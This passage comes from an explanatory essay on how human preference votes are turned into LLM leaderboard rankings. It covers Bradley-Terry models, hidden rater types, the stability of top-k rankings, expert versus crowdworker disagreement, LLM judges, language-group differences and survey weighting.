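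This is mildly reassuring about single votes, but the researchers chose a slope of 1, at which votes follow utility closely, and their simulated people differ only by topic. The harmonic method also needs many votes to be reliable. On the hardest mix, with 32 votes per context, it found the right order in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million. Ranking five models with a million contexts would take 32 million votes, more than three times Arena's total.

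### One slope for everyone, and one scale

These methods require everyone to have the same slope. The models can be ranked without knowing its value, because dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't change their order. But if slopes differ between people, repeated votes identify only the product of a person's slope and gain. For example, the 30% who pick A 4.7% of the time may have a slope of 5 and lose 0.6, or a slope of 15 and lose 0.2. Every vote and every repeat has the same probability in both cases, but in the second, the average gain from A is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, so A is better on average instead of B.

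These methods treat a consistent person as one who cares a lot. But a British reader may pick the answer with British spelling 99% of the time and hardly care about it, while someone choosing between two pieces of medical advice may care a great deal and still waver. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but doesn't assume that the scale recovers the noise in people's judgements, because disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or real differences in preference. To separate intensity from consistency, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as how long people would wait for the answer they prefer.

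The harmonic estimates are also less reliable when people remember their earlier answers, as is the measure of lasting disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues derive. If everyone repeats their first answer, the estimates will always favour the winner of the ordinary vote, and the repeated votes add nothing.

Even with a shared slope, adding up utilities assumes that a unit means the same for everyone. A scale from 0 to 1 limits any one person's influence on the total, but it doesn't make 0.2 for a student checking homework equal to 0.2 for a patient reading about a drug. In the first example, B's advantage disappears if a unit of the majority's utility gets 1.29 times the weight of a unit of the minority's. The votes don't determine this relative weight, so somebody has to choose it.

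Shirali and colleagues nevertheless offer an argument for averaging. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change their votes, so it shouldn't change how a good summary ranks the models either. The rule "choose the model that is best for the worst-off person" fails this test, because the constant can change who is worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities pass, and they add that unequal weights would need a strong justification. This narrows the choice if votes are the only evidence, but it doesn't show that the average is the right goal. Aiyer and Shao say they take no position on that.

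### Hidden types of rater

A developer who can't measure intensity of preference might settle for knowing what kinds of people are voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects votes but is missing from the data, such as a rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or mistakes the rater made while tired.

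They prove that even with hidden context, Bradley–Terry still ranks answers by win rate, or Borda count, when all pairs are equally common. If each person always votes for the answer they find more useful, the win rate depends only on how each person ranks the answers. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and each lose 0.05 in utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 0.8. Including the information raises average utility by 0.12 but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

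Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the win rate and average utility give the same order if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility. This assumption fits careless raters better than raters with different needs. In general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from pairwise votes affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data. The win rate can rank answers differently from average utility even if a majority prefers the answer with higher average utility in every pair.

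Their experiment used a dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to get around safety rules, a scoring model trained on the helpfulness votes scored an unsafe answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both sets without labels to tell them apart. The combined scores therefore reflect neither instruction. The evaluator can easily fix this here by recording which instruction each rater received.

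Estimating the mix of rater types is harder when nobody knows what the types are. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that one vote per person between two answers can't reveal the mix. Suppose half of the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Their votes will split 50–50 whichever two lengths a site compares. Raters who don't care about length would also split 50–50 on every pair, so comparing a wider range of lengths doesn't help.

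Asking each person to pick the best of three answers helps. Suppose the short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and utility is 2 × length for raters who like length and −2 × length for raters who dislike it. A rater chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^utility, which is the Bradley–Terry rule extended to three options. Raters who like length then pick the short, medium and long answers 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the time, and raters who dislike it pick them 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% of the time.

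| Population | Any two answers | Short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 50–50 | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The medium answer distinguishes the types, because few people with a strong taste in either direction choose it. A three-way choice provides two comparisons by the same person, since the chosen answer beats both of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that such choices, one per person, identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people, enough variety among the answers, and utility that is a weighted sum of features the analyst already knows, such as length or tone. If raters split over something the analyst didn't list, the theorem doesn't apply.

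Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without a list of features. They assume that utilities follow a bell-shaped distribution and ask whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Suppose that A ties with C, and that C has a near-identical copy, so all three pairs split 50–50. Bradley–Terry would give the three answers equal scores and predict that A gets a third of the choices when people see all three. But A would get half, because the people who prefer C to A also prefer its copy to A. They prove that votes on pairs can't reveal such correlations but that best-of-three choices can, up to the overall level and scale of the utilities.

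A three-way choice still can't separate intensity from consistency. In the length example, a weight of 2 could belong to someone who cares a lot about length or to someone who cares a little but chooses very consistently.

A site that records who cast each vote can also sort raters by their voting records. Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one that picks the longer answer 80% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. If someone picks the longer answer in four of five votes, the odds are 64 to 1 that they belong to the first type. Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between estimating each rater's type from the current description of the types and updating that description. The analyst must choose the number of types, and the method doesn't identify what distinguishes them. A group that likes long answers could consist of lawyers, or of people who asked harder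 questions.

### A top three that fails 40% of users

Someone who tries the top three models on a leaderboard needs at least one of them to suit them. Haghtalab and colleagues show that we can't determine from pairwise votes whether one will. They construct two populations that rank six models as follows, from best to worst.

| Population | Share of users | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A B C D E F |
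| 1 | 40% | F E D C B A |
| 2 | 10% each | A B C F D E; C B D F E A; C D A F B E; A E B F D C; B E D F A C; A D E F C B; A D E F B C; B C E F A D; B C E F D A; A C D F E B |

In both populations, for every pair of models, 60% of users prefer the one with the earlier letter. Bradley–Terry therefore produces the same ranking, A to F, for both. In population 2, everyone's favourite model is A, B or C, so the top three serve all users well. In population 1, 40% of users rank those three last. A top three of A, B and F would include everyone's favourite.

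In populations 1 and 2, 40% of users prefer F to A, 40% prefer F to B and 40% prefer F to C. In population 1 the same people hold all three preferences, while in population 2 nobody does. An evaluator can tell the two populations apart only by asking the same person about several pairs.

Haghtalab and colleagues express this goal as *local stability*, a condition from the theory of electing committees. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything in the set. A group large enough to fill one of three places should not have all three filled by models it likes less than one that was left out. In population 1, the top three of A, B and C is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of them. A ranking is locally stable if its top k are stable for every k. The standard ranking of population 1 also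 fails at k = 4 and k = 5, where the limits are 25% and 20%.

Their mechanism fills the k places in rounds. The first round fills about half of them with models chosen to suit as many users as possible. The platform then sets aside the users whose favourite among the chosen models compares well with what they could expect from a random draw of suitable sets. The next round fills about half of the remaining places for everyone else, and so on. To build a full ranking, the platform can select sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and list them one after another, leaving out repeats. A simpler variant adds one model per round.

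The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k, with an extra factor that depends on the precision required. Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user, so even a top ten would need a recruited panel or visitors willing to vote many more times. The platform must also choose each pair based on earlier answers, so it can't apply the mechanism to votes it has already collected.

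The theoretical guarantee is weak. For a set of k models, at most about 16/k of users prefer any given outside model to the whole set. For a top ten, that limit is 160%, so it has no effect. The guarantee for full rankings is about four times looser and has no effect for the first 64 places.

The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 leading models in an Arena dataset and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users, who ranked the models roughly as votes in that category did. The Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable only at cut-offs k = 4 and k = 5 when users stayed close to their group's order, and only at k = 5 when they varied more. When they varied a great deal, no large group objected and the ranking was stable. Both versions of the new mechanism were stable at every k in every setting. Because the groups were categories of prompt,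 the experiment doesn't show how often real groups of people are left out.

Local stability and the methods for average utility also make different assumptions about how users vote. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes by it, whereas Aiyer and Shao need users to contradict themselves, because how often they do so is the only evidence of how strong their preferences are. A platform that collects repeated votes could check which assumption fits better. If users never contradict themselves, the platform can look for groups that the top-ranked models fail to serve, but it can't estimate how much those groups lose.

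### If the target is a majority

One vote from each member of a random sample is enough to identify which of two models most people would vote for. This requires no assumption about slopes or hidden types, and no exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. Everyone counts equally, and nobody gains by pretending to care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise win rates for underweighting strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A majority vote is a sensible rule for a company that must choose between two models and has no evidence about how much the choice matters to each person.

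But a majority target gives a slight preference the same weight as a serious need. It would drop the Pell Grant information and choose A in the first example. With more than two models, it can also favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. One gets a utility of 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium and 0 from short. Another gets 4 from short, 1 from medium and 0 from long. The third gets 1 from medium and 0 from the others. Medium summaries win 50.3% of the votes against either alternative, but their average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for long or short ones.

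A majority target also doesn't protect the 40% who want F. How much this matters depends on how people use the ranking. If a company installs only the top model for everyone, local stability doesn't help, because with k = 1 the limit is 100% of users and any model passes. If people can choose from the first few models, a ranking built from majorities can fill all of those places with models that suit the same 60%.

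## How much results change when the raters change

A ranking can correctly describe the preferences of the people who voted and still be wrong about everyone else's. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared the votes of different groups, ideally on the same pairs of answers. The groups disagree about many individual pairs, yet the rankings built from their votes can be identical. Both results depend heavily on chance, so neither shows as much about the groups' preferences as it seems to.

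### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field and that the whole pool of raters had 227 people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this design to measure what changes when an evaluator hires one group instead of the other.

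Two raters from the same group often disagree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Jha therefore limits the main analysis to the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 items). Jha repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an older benchmark for which its own authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same items. On 246 such items, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time (21 items).

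Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous items are probably easier than the rest. The rate for all 10,461 items depends on how the analyst treats cases where two raters in a group disagree. It is 2.5% if every disagreement counts as a tie, and 29.8% if a disagreement counts as a win for answer A whenever either rater chose A.

However, two groups with identical preferences would also choose opposite winners sometimes. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, picks the better answer 82% of the time. A pair of raters is then unanimously right with probability 0.82² = 0.672 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.18² = 0.032. Among items where both pairs are unanimous, they choose opposite winners with probability

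2 × 0.672 × 0.032 / (0.672 + 0.032)² ≈ 9%

So the 9.2% doesn't show by itself that experts and crowdworkers want different things, or even that one group is more accurate. The missing comparison is how often raters from the same group disagree. Leaving ties aside, let P be the chance that a random member of a group prefers answer A on a given item. Averaged over items,

D(expert, crowdworker) − ½ [D(two experts) + D(two crowdworkers)] = average of (P_expert − P_crowd)²

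where D is the rate of disagreement. If an expert and a crowdworker disagree on 40% of items, two experts on 35% and two crowdworkers on 33%, the excess is 6 percentage points. The groups' vote probabilities then typically differ by √0.06, or about 24 points. An excess of zero would mean that the groups vote alike on every item. MultiPref has two raters from each group on each item, so anyone with the data can calculate all three rates.

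### Why identical rankings are weak evidence

Experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, despite their disagreements on single items. The two groups in MT-Bench also agreed on the order of its six models. Four of the five tie-breaking rules that Jha tried on MultiPref left the order unchanged. The fifth changed the rank of four models, apparently because it treated answers A and B differently and B won far more often than A in this dataset.

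Averaging explains much of this stability. If experts reverse 100 of a model's wins and 100 of its losses, its win rate stays the same. Rankings also stay the same when the models' win rates are too far apart for a small change to reorder them. In Jha, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gap between two models depends on both shifts, so it changed more, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

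If these changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, a gap of 0.8 points is 0.31 standard deviations wide and has a 38% chance of reversing. One pair of neighbours in the MultiPref ranking was that close and did not swap. The chance of reversing falls to 5% when the gap is about 4.3 points.

Jha then considers a larger set of K models, evenly spaced over the same range of win rates (about 20 points). If each pair of neighbours has a chance p of swapping, the chance that at least one pair swaps is 1 − (1 − p)^(K−1).

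| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that some model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that a change of raters shifts each model's score independently, that the shifts are Gaussian, and that the models are evenly spaced. Jha argues that models on real leaderboards cluster more tightly, so the true chances are higher. That holds only if the range of scores stays fixed. A longer list often includes much weaker models, which widens the range and can leave the gaps between models as large as before.

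Jha's check on the six-model figure is less convincing. When Jha resampled the items and recomputed both rankings, the rankings differed 28% of the time, which matches the table almost exactly. But the table assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that some model moves must be at least that high. Putting the real gaps into the same formula gives about 62%. Resampling items also measures a different risk, because it changes the prompts but keeps the votes on each one. The match is probably a coincidence, and the identical rankings are even weaker evidence of stability than Jha suggests.

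Some of the 1.9-point shift must be noise, however. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. Given how often the two groups' labels differed under the rule Jha used for the ranking, chance would produce shifts of about 1 point even if the groups had the same preferences. Removing this noise leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and lowers the chance that some model moves in a ten-model ranking only from 0.86 to about 0.8.

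Models are much closer together at the top of Arena's leaderboard. The top fifteen in the November 2026 table span about 5 points of win rate, so neighbours are about a third of a point apart on average. If a change of raters moved Arena's models as much as it moved MultiPref's, neighbours that far apart would have about a 45% chance of swapping places. A similar change would almost never reverse a gap as large as MultiPref's 11.1 points, which is more than four standard deviations wide.

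*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) shows the same contrast between items and rankings for video models. Seven people compared videos from six models and agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time on average, yet a vision-language model that scored the videos separately ranked the models in the same order as the human votes did. Two random orders of six models would match only once in 720 tries, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But the human votes sorted the models into three clearly separated tiers, and the paper claims agreement only on the tiers.

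### LLM judges agree more with the crowd

Developers often validate an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether this agreement rate depends on who those people are, using three open-weight judges on 2,500 MultiPref items each. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the main comparison uses the items on which its verdict stayed the same.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
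|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three confidence intervals exclude zero. When every item is included and the two orders are averaged, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals reach zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many items missed the threshold that Jha had set in advance. The lean towards the crowd is consistent in direction, but its size is uncertain.

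The judges may agree more with the crowd than with the experts because the crowd's labels contain less noise, even if they don't share its taste. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers want exactly the same thing, but the crowd's majority reflects it on 80% of items and the experts' majority on 75%. A judge that always found the preferred answer would agree with the crowd 5 percentage points more often. Jha proposed an explanation based on noise but withdrew it because it predicts that more consistent judges should lean further towards the crowd, and the three judges showed the opposite pattern. However, three judges would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The judges may instead lean towards the crowd because developers train these models on preferences from paid crowdworkers, but Jha could not test this without knowing the training data.

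Whatever the cause, a developer who found that the judge agreed with people 54% of the time would have found 47% agreement if they had hired experts. The judge's output format, a seemingly trivial choice, had an even larger effect. When Jha asked one judge for a single digit instead of a small structured record, it gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 items.

### Rankings for one person

Results can also differ between individual raters, not just between groups. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) selected the 115 users who had cast at least 25 votes in an early Arena dataset with 20 models. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the global one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that the global leaderboard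 misleads most users.

The small number of votes per user is a reason to doubt this. Users had 59 prompts on average, and each vote compared two of 20 models, so a typical user judged each model about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√6 ≈ 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between a strong model and a mediocre one.

We can estimate the correlation that would appear if everyone had the same preferences. Suppose the models' true win rates are evenly spread from 25% to 75%, which gives them a standard deviation of about 15 points. Chance errors of 21 points then limit the expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones to

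15 / √(15² + 21²) ≈ 0.58

For a user with 25 votes, the errors grow to about 32 points and the expected correlation falls to 0.42. Most users probably had fewer than the average of 59 votes, because a few active ones (the highest had 380 prompts) pull the average up. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce a correlation close to the observed 0.43, so the correlation can't establish whether users' tastes differ.

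The Bradley–Terry figure is even harder to interpret. Elo and Bradley–Terry were applied to the same votes, so different preferences can't explain why one gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths personal rankings towards the aggregate, but a user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes. Smoothing could pull them towards a tie, but not towards the aggregate ranking, which isn't used in the calculation.

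A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry can't be fitted reliably to so few votes. If a model wins every vote, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. A model with a true win rate of 70% wins six votes in a row 12% of the time, so many users will have at least one undefeated model. If a user has several, their order depends on when the software stops raising their scores.

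Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, their error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average ratings for every user. This suggests that some differences between users are real. But the test had only 18 users, and the researchers chose the predictor's design based on its results for those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

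A better test would split each user's votes in half at random. If personal rankings capture lasting preferences, adding a user's ranking from one half should improve on predictions of the other half made from the global ranking alone.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about how much people's preferences overlap. The study brought back 530 people two years after they had rated chatbot answers. It tested one model trained on everyone's earlier ratings together and another that also learned a profile for each person. In blind conversations, people preferred both to the untrained model, but the personal profiles added only a marginal benefit. If individual preferences had almost nothing in common with the aggregate, as a correlation of 0.04 implies, pooled training should have helped much less. The small gain from personal profiles is weaker evidence that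 people are alike, because each person had supplied only a few dozen ratings and their preferences may have changed in two years.

### Arena votes in different languages

Grouping votes gives each ranking more data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* divides 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models by language, language family and task. The top five models globally move by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for separate language families. Grok-4, third overall, comes last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Scores are also much further apart within language groups than globally, which the researchers take as a sign that people who share a language largely agree.

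Their most striking figure is that 72% of decisive votes "cancel", meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets them. This is weak evidence of conflicting groups. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. Such a split can arise as easily from individual raters wavering as from groups of raters disagreeing.

The wide spread of scores within groups has a similar problem. The researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, but connecting 52 models takes comparisons on at least 51 different pairs. With so little data, many models are undefeated or winless and receive extreme scores. The researchers then tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings from small groups look more accurate than they are. They report that random groups of votes produced smaller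 spreads, but that comparison is informative only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

The paper also finds that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, and the set covers a vote if any of its five rankings does. This test is very easy to pass. Any ranking with widely spaced scores, paired with its exact reverse, covers nearly every vote even if all voters choose at random, because one of the two gives a high probability to whichever model the voter picks. One set of five that the researchers selected came from votes in Thai, on Dutch creativity prompts, on Japanese mathematics, on Arabic coding and on Romanian general knowledge. These groups seem unlikely to represent the main types of Arena user.

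The paper also understates how well the global ranking separates models. It says a 50-point lead on Arena's website means winning 53% of votes, but on Arena's scale the figure is 57%.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for language differences. Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models whose winner changes with the language of the prompt. For the five most contested pairs, two language groups drawn at random, in proportion to their votes, favoured different models 42–47% of the time. Chance will have exaggerated these figures, because these are the most extreme pairs. But Khalaf and colleagues also used 80% of the votes to choose a mix of models that protected the worst-served language group, and tested it on the other 20%. On those held-out votes, this mix gave that group a higher win rate than a mix chosen for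 the average voter did. Chance differences between groups would not have carried over to new votes.

Language groups seem to differ, though the reason isn't clear. Polish speakers may have different tastes from English speakers, or a model may write worse in Polish than in English. The second explanation doesn't involve a difference between people, because English speakers who also knew Polish would cast the same votes on the Polish answers. Someone choosing a model for Polish customers needs the Polish result either way.

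### When each rater brings a different topic

The same problem affects studies that collect much more information about their raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They chose their own prompts and scored up to four answers to the first prompt in each conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among raters in the United States.

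PRISM showed early on that the choice of raters could matter, but it can't show how much of a shift comes from the raters' judgements rather than the prompts they chose. Each conversation had only one participant, so no two people scored the same answers. Suppose everyone prefers model A to model B on the same 80% of travel prompts and the same 30% of political ones. A group that asks about travel 80% of the time and politics the rest will prefer A in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of its votes. A group that asks about travel only 20% of the time will prefer A in 40%, so the two groups will rank the models differently even though they agree about every answer.

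Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They asked participants to hold equal numbers of open, values-based and controversial conversations, and analysed a balanced subset of 1,246 people. This helps, but people still chose different subjects within each type. The researchers also found that preferences differed even when people wrote nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", asked by seven religious and seven non-religious participants. But these people didn't necessarily see the same answers, and each scored them only once, so variation in the answers and noise in the scores could both have contributed to the difference.

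Small groups' rankings can also shift by chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, first place was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. A regional group of about that size could therefore show a shift of several places even if its members had the same preferences as everyone else. Larger samples reduce this noise, but differences between groups can remain. For example, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports an average shift of 2.8 places between age groups.

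To separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the topics, an evaluator has to show the same prompts and answers to people from each group. Most raters then judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and they may not know what the original user needed. An evaluator can also collect votes on people's own prompts to measure how well the models serve each group in practice, and use the votes on shared prompts to measure how much of the difference between groups comes from taste.

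### Whether experts see more or want something else

Even if the comparison of disagreement rates shows a real gap between experts and crowdworkers, the gap could have two causes. Experts may share the crowd's priorities but notice errors that crowdworkers miss. Or they may have different priorities, in which case replacing the crowd with experts changes whose preference the ranking describes.

Some people choose answers with more errors. In a sample of 50 fact-checked for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, and a specialist would be more likely to catch them. But most of the sample was about recommendations, feelings or opinions, where expert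 knowledge of facts would have changed little.

Experts also disagree among themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts scored chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and the most lenient rater's average was 0.55 points above the strictest rater's. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient rater gave an answer's handling of boundaries a 4, the strict one gave it a 2. Such consistent gaps suggest different standards rather than carelessness. They don't always change pairwise votes, though. An expert who scores every answer two points lower than another will still pick the same winner, but one who marks down only answers that ignore a patient's culture may pick a different one.

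A small study by Cao and colleagues supports the population reading. Seven people compared 21 pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. Two raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on which answer had more of a particular quality 92.8% of the time. These raters mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. However, the researchers picked the cases by hand and didn't compare experts with a crowd.

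MultiPref could help explain why experts and crowdworkers disagree, because its raters also voted separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An analyst could look at the truthfulness votes on the roughly 265 items where the two groups chose opposite winners. If both groups found the same answer more truthful, they probably had different priorities. If they disagreed about truthfulness, a fact-check could show which group was mistaken. The truthfulness votes aren't fully independent of the overall choice, since someone who likes an answer may be more inclined to believe it.

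An experiment would show more clearly whether crowdworkers disagree with experts because they miss errors or because they have different priorities. An evaluator could find items on which the crowd's favourite contains an error, and ask the same crowdworkers to judge them again. Half would see a note explaining the error, and the other half would not, to show how many people change their vote anyway. If 60% switched to the experts' choice with the note and 20% without it, the note would have changed the votes of 40% of the raters, who had presumably missed the error or its importance. Many raters who understood the note but kept their original choice would have different priorities from the experts.

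Some cases would remain ambiguous. One user in the fact-checking study asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. Such a user might reject the note too, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to count the vote as a mistake or a preference.

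## Choosing a target population and weighting votes to match it

A ranking can change when the raters change, so its publisher needs to decide whose preference it should describe. Weighting the votes can then correct a sample that has the wrong mix of known groups, but it can't supply the views of people who never voted.

### Whom to count, and what to count

The right population depends on the decision. A government that plans to offer a chatbot to every citizen needs to know what adults in general prefer, including those who have never used one. A magazine comparing chatbot subscriptions needs the preferences of AI users, and a bank choosing a model for its help desk needs those of its customers. A hospital might ask both doctors and patients to judge medical answers, since the answers affect patients even if only doctors type the questions.

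Evaluators must also choose whether to count each person or each conversation equally. Suppose an app has 100 customers, of whom 90 hold one conversation a week and ten hold 20 each. The heavy users prefer model A 70% of the time and the others prefer it 40% of the time. Model A's share of the vote is 43% if each person counts once, but 61% if each conversation counts once, because the heavy users hold 200 of the 290 conversations. A company that wants to keep as many subscribers as possible needs the first figure, while one that wants as many good conversations as possible needs the second.

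Counting votes also favours heavy users, and among them those who choose to vote. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of Arena voters cast 22% of the votes on models that didn't change, about 28 times as many per voter as everyone else. They identified voters by network address, so a classroom sharing one connection counts as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work counts as two. Frequent voters also seem to judge differently. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

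An analyst can give each person equal influence by dividing each vote's weight by the number of votes its voter cast. This requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, notes that Arena's 2025 data release identifies voters only within a single session. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* had no voter identities and treated each vote as coming from a separate user.

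### How weighting works and what it costs

Post-stratification gives each group a weight equal to its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose that young people make up half of a sample but a quarter of the population, and that A wins 60% of the votes among them and 45% among everyone else. The raw result is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%

Young people get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the others get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weighted result is

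0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 45% = 48.75%

A has gone from winning to losing, although nobody has changed a vote.

Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it now depends more heavily on fewer people. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, give the usual measure of this cost, the *effective sample size*:

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

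With 500 votes at a weight of 0.5 and 500 at 1.5, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,250 = 800, so the 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 800 unweighted ones. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.5 points, so A's 48.75% is too close to 50% to show that A would lose. If some people voted several times, the 1,000 votes carry even less information.

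Weighting on many traits at once soon leaves too few raters in each combination of traits. Six age bands, four levels of education, two sexes and ten regions make 480 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 averages about two people in each. *Raking* needs only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the education totals, and so on, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample matches them all. Sarig and colleagues warn that a raked sample can still have the wrong mix of combinations, such as too few young people without degrees.

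Calculating a separate weight for each trait and multiplying the weights together is simpler, but it can overcorrect. In *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) targeted the citizens of South Korea and surveyed 6,174 of them about social questions. People aged 60 and over made up 19.96% of the population but 11.47% of the respondents, so each needed a weight of about 1.74. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the weights for age and sex by separate ones for education, region and income.

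As an extreme case, suppose that half of a population is old and half is young, and that all the young people have degrees and none of the old people do. If a quarter of the sample is old, each old person gets a weight of 2 for age and 2 for lacking a degree, which multiply to 4. Old people then make up 75% of the weighted sample instead of 50%. Raking avoids this because once the ages match, the education totals also match, so it makes no further correction.

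### When census weights are wrong

Analysts often weight online samples to match a census, which describes all adults rather than AI users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Adoption rises with education and falls with age, so Zou multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by an estimate of the share who use AI. For example, if 70% of 40 million young adults and 30% of 60 million older adults use AI, there are 28 million young users and 18 million older ones, so young people make up 40% of adults but 61% of users.

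The choice of target changed the results much more than the details of the weighting did.

| Weighted to match | Mainly use ChatGPT | Mainly use Gemini | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw sample) | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 |
| AI users, by age and education | 58.2% | 25.4% | about 1,800 |
| All US adults | 52.0% | 30.5% | about 620 |

Census weights make the few older users in the sample represent all older adults, including the many who don't use AI. Only 72 of Zou's respondents were 65 or over, while more than a fifth of American adults are. This weighting gives older users too much influence if the target population is AI users, and it can't make the sample represent all adults because the sample contains no non-users.

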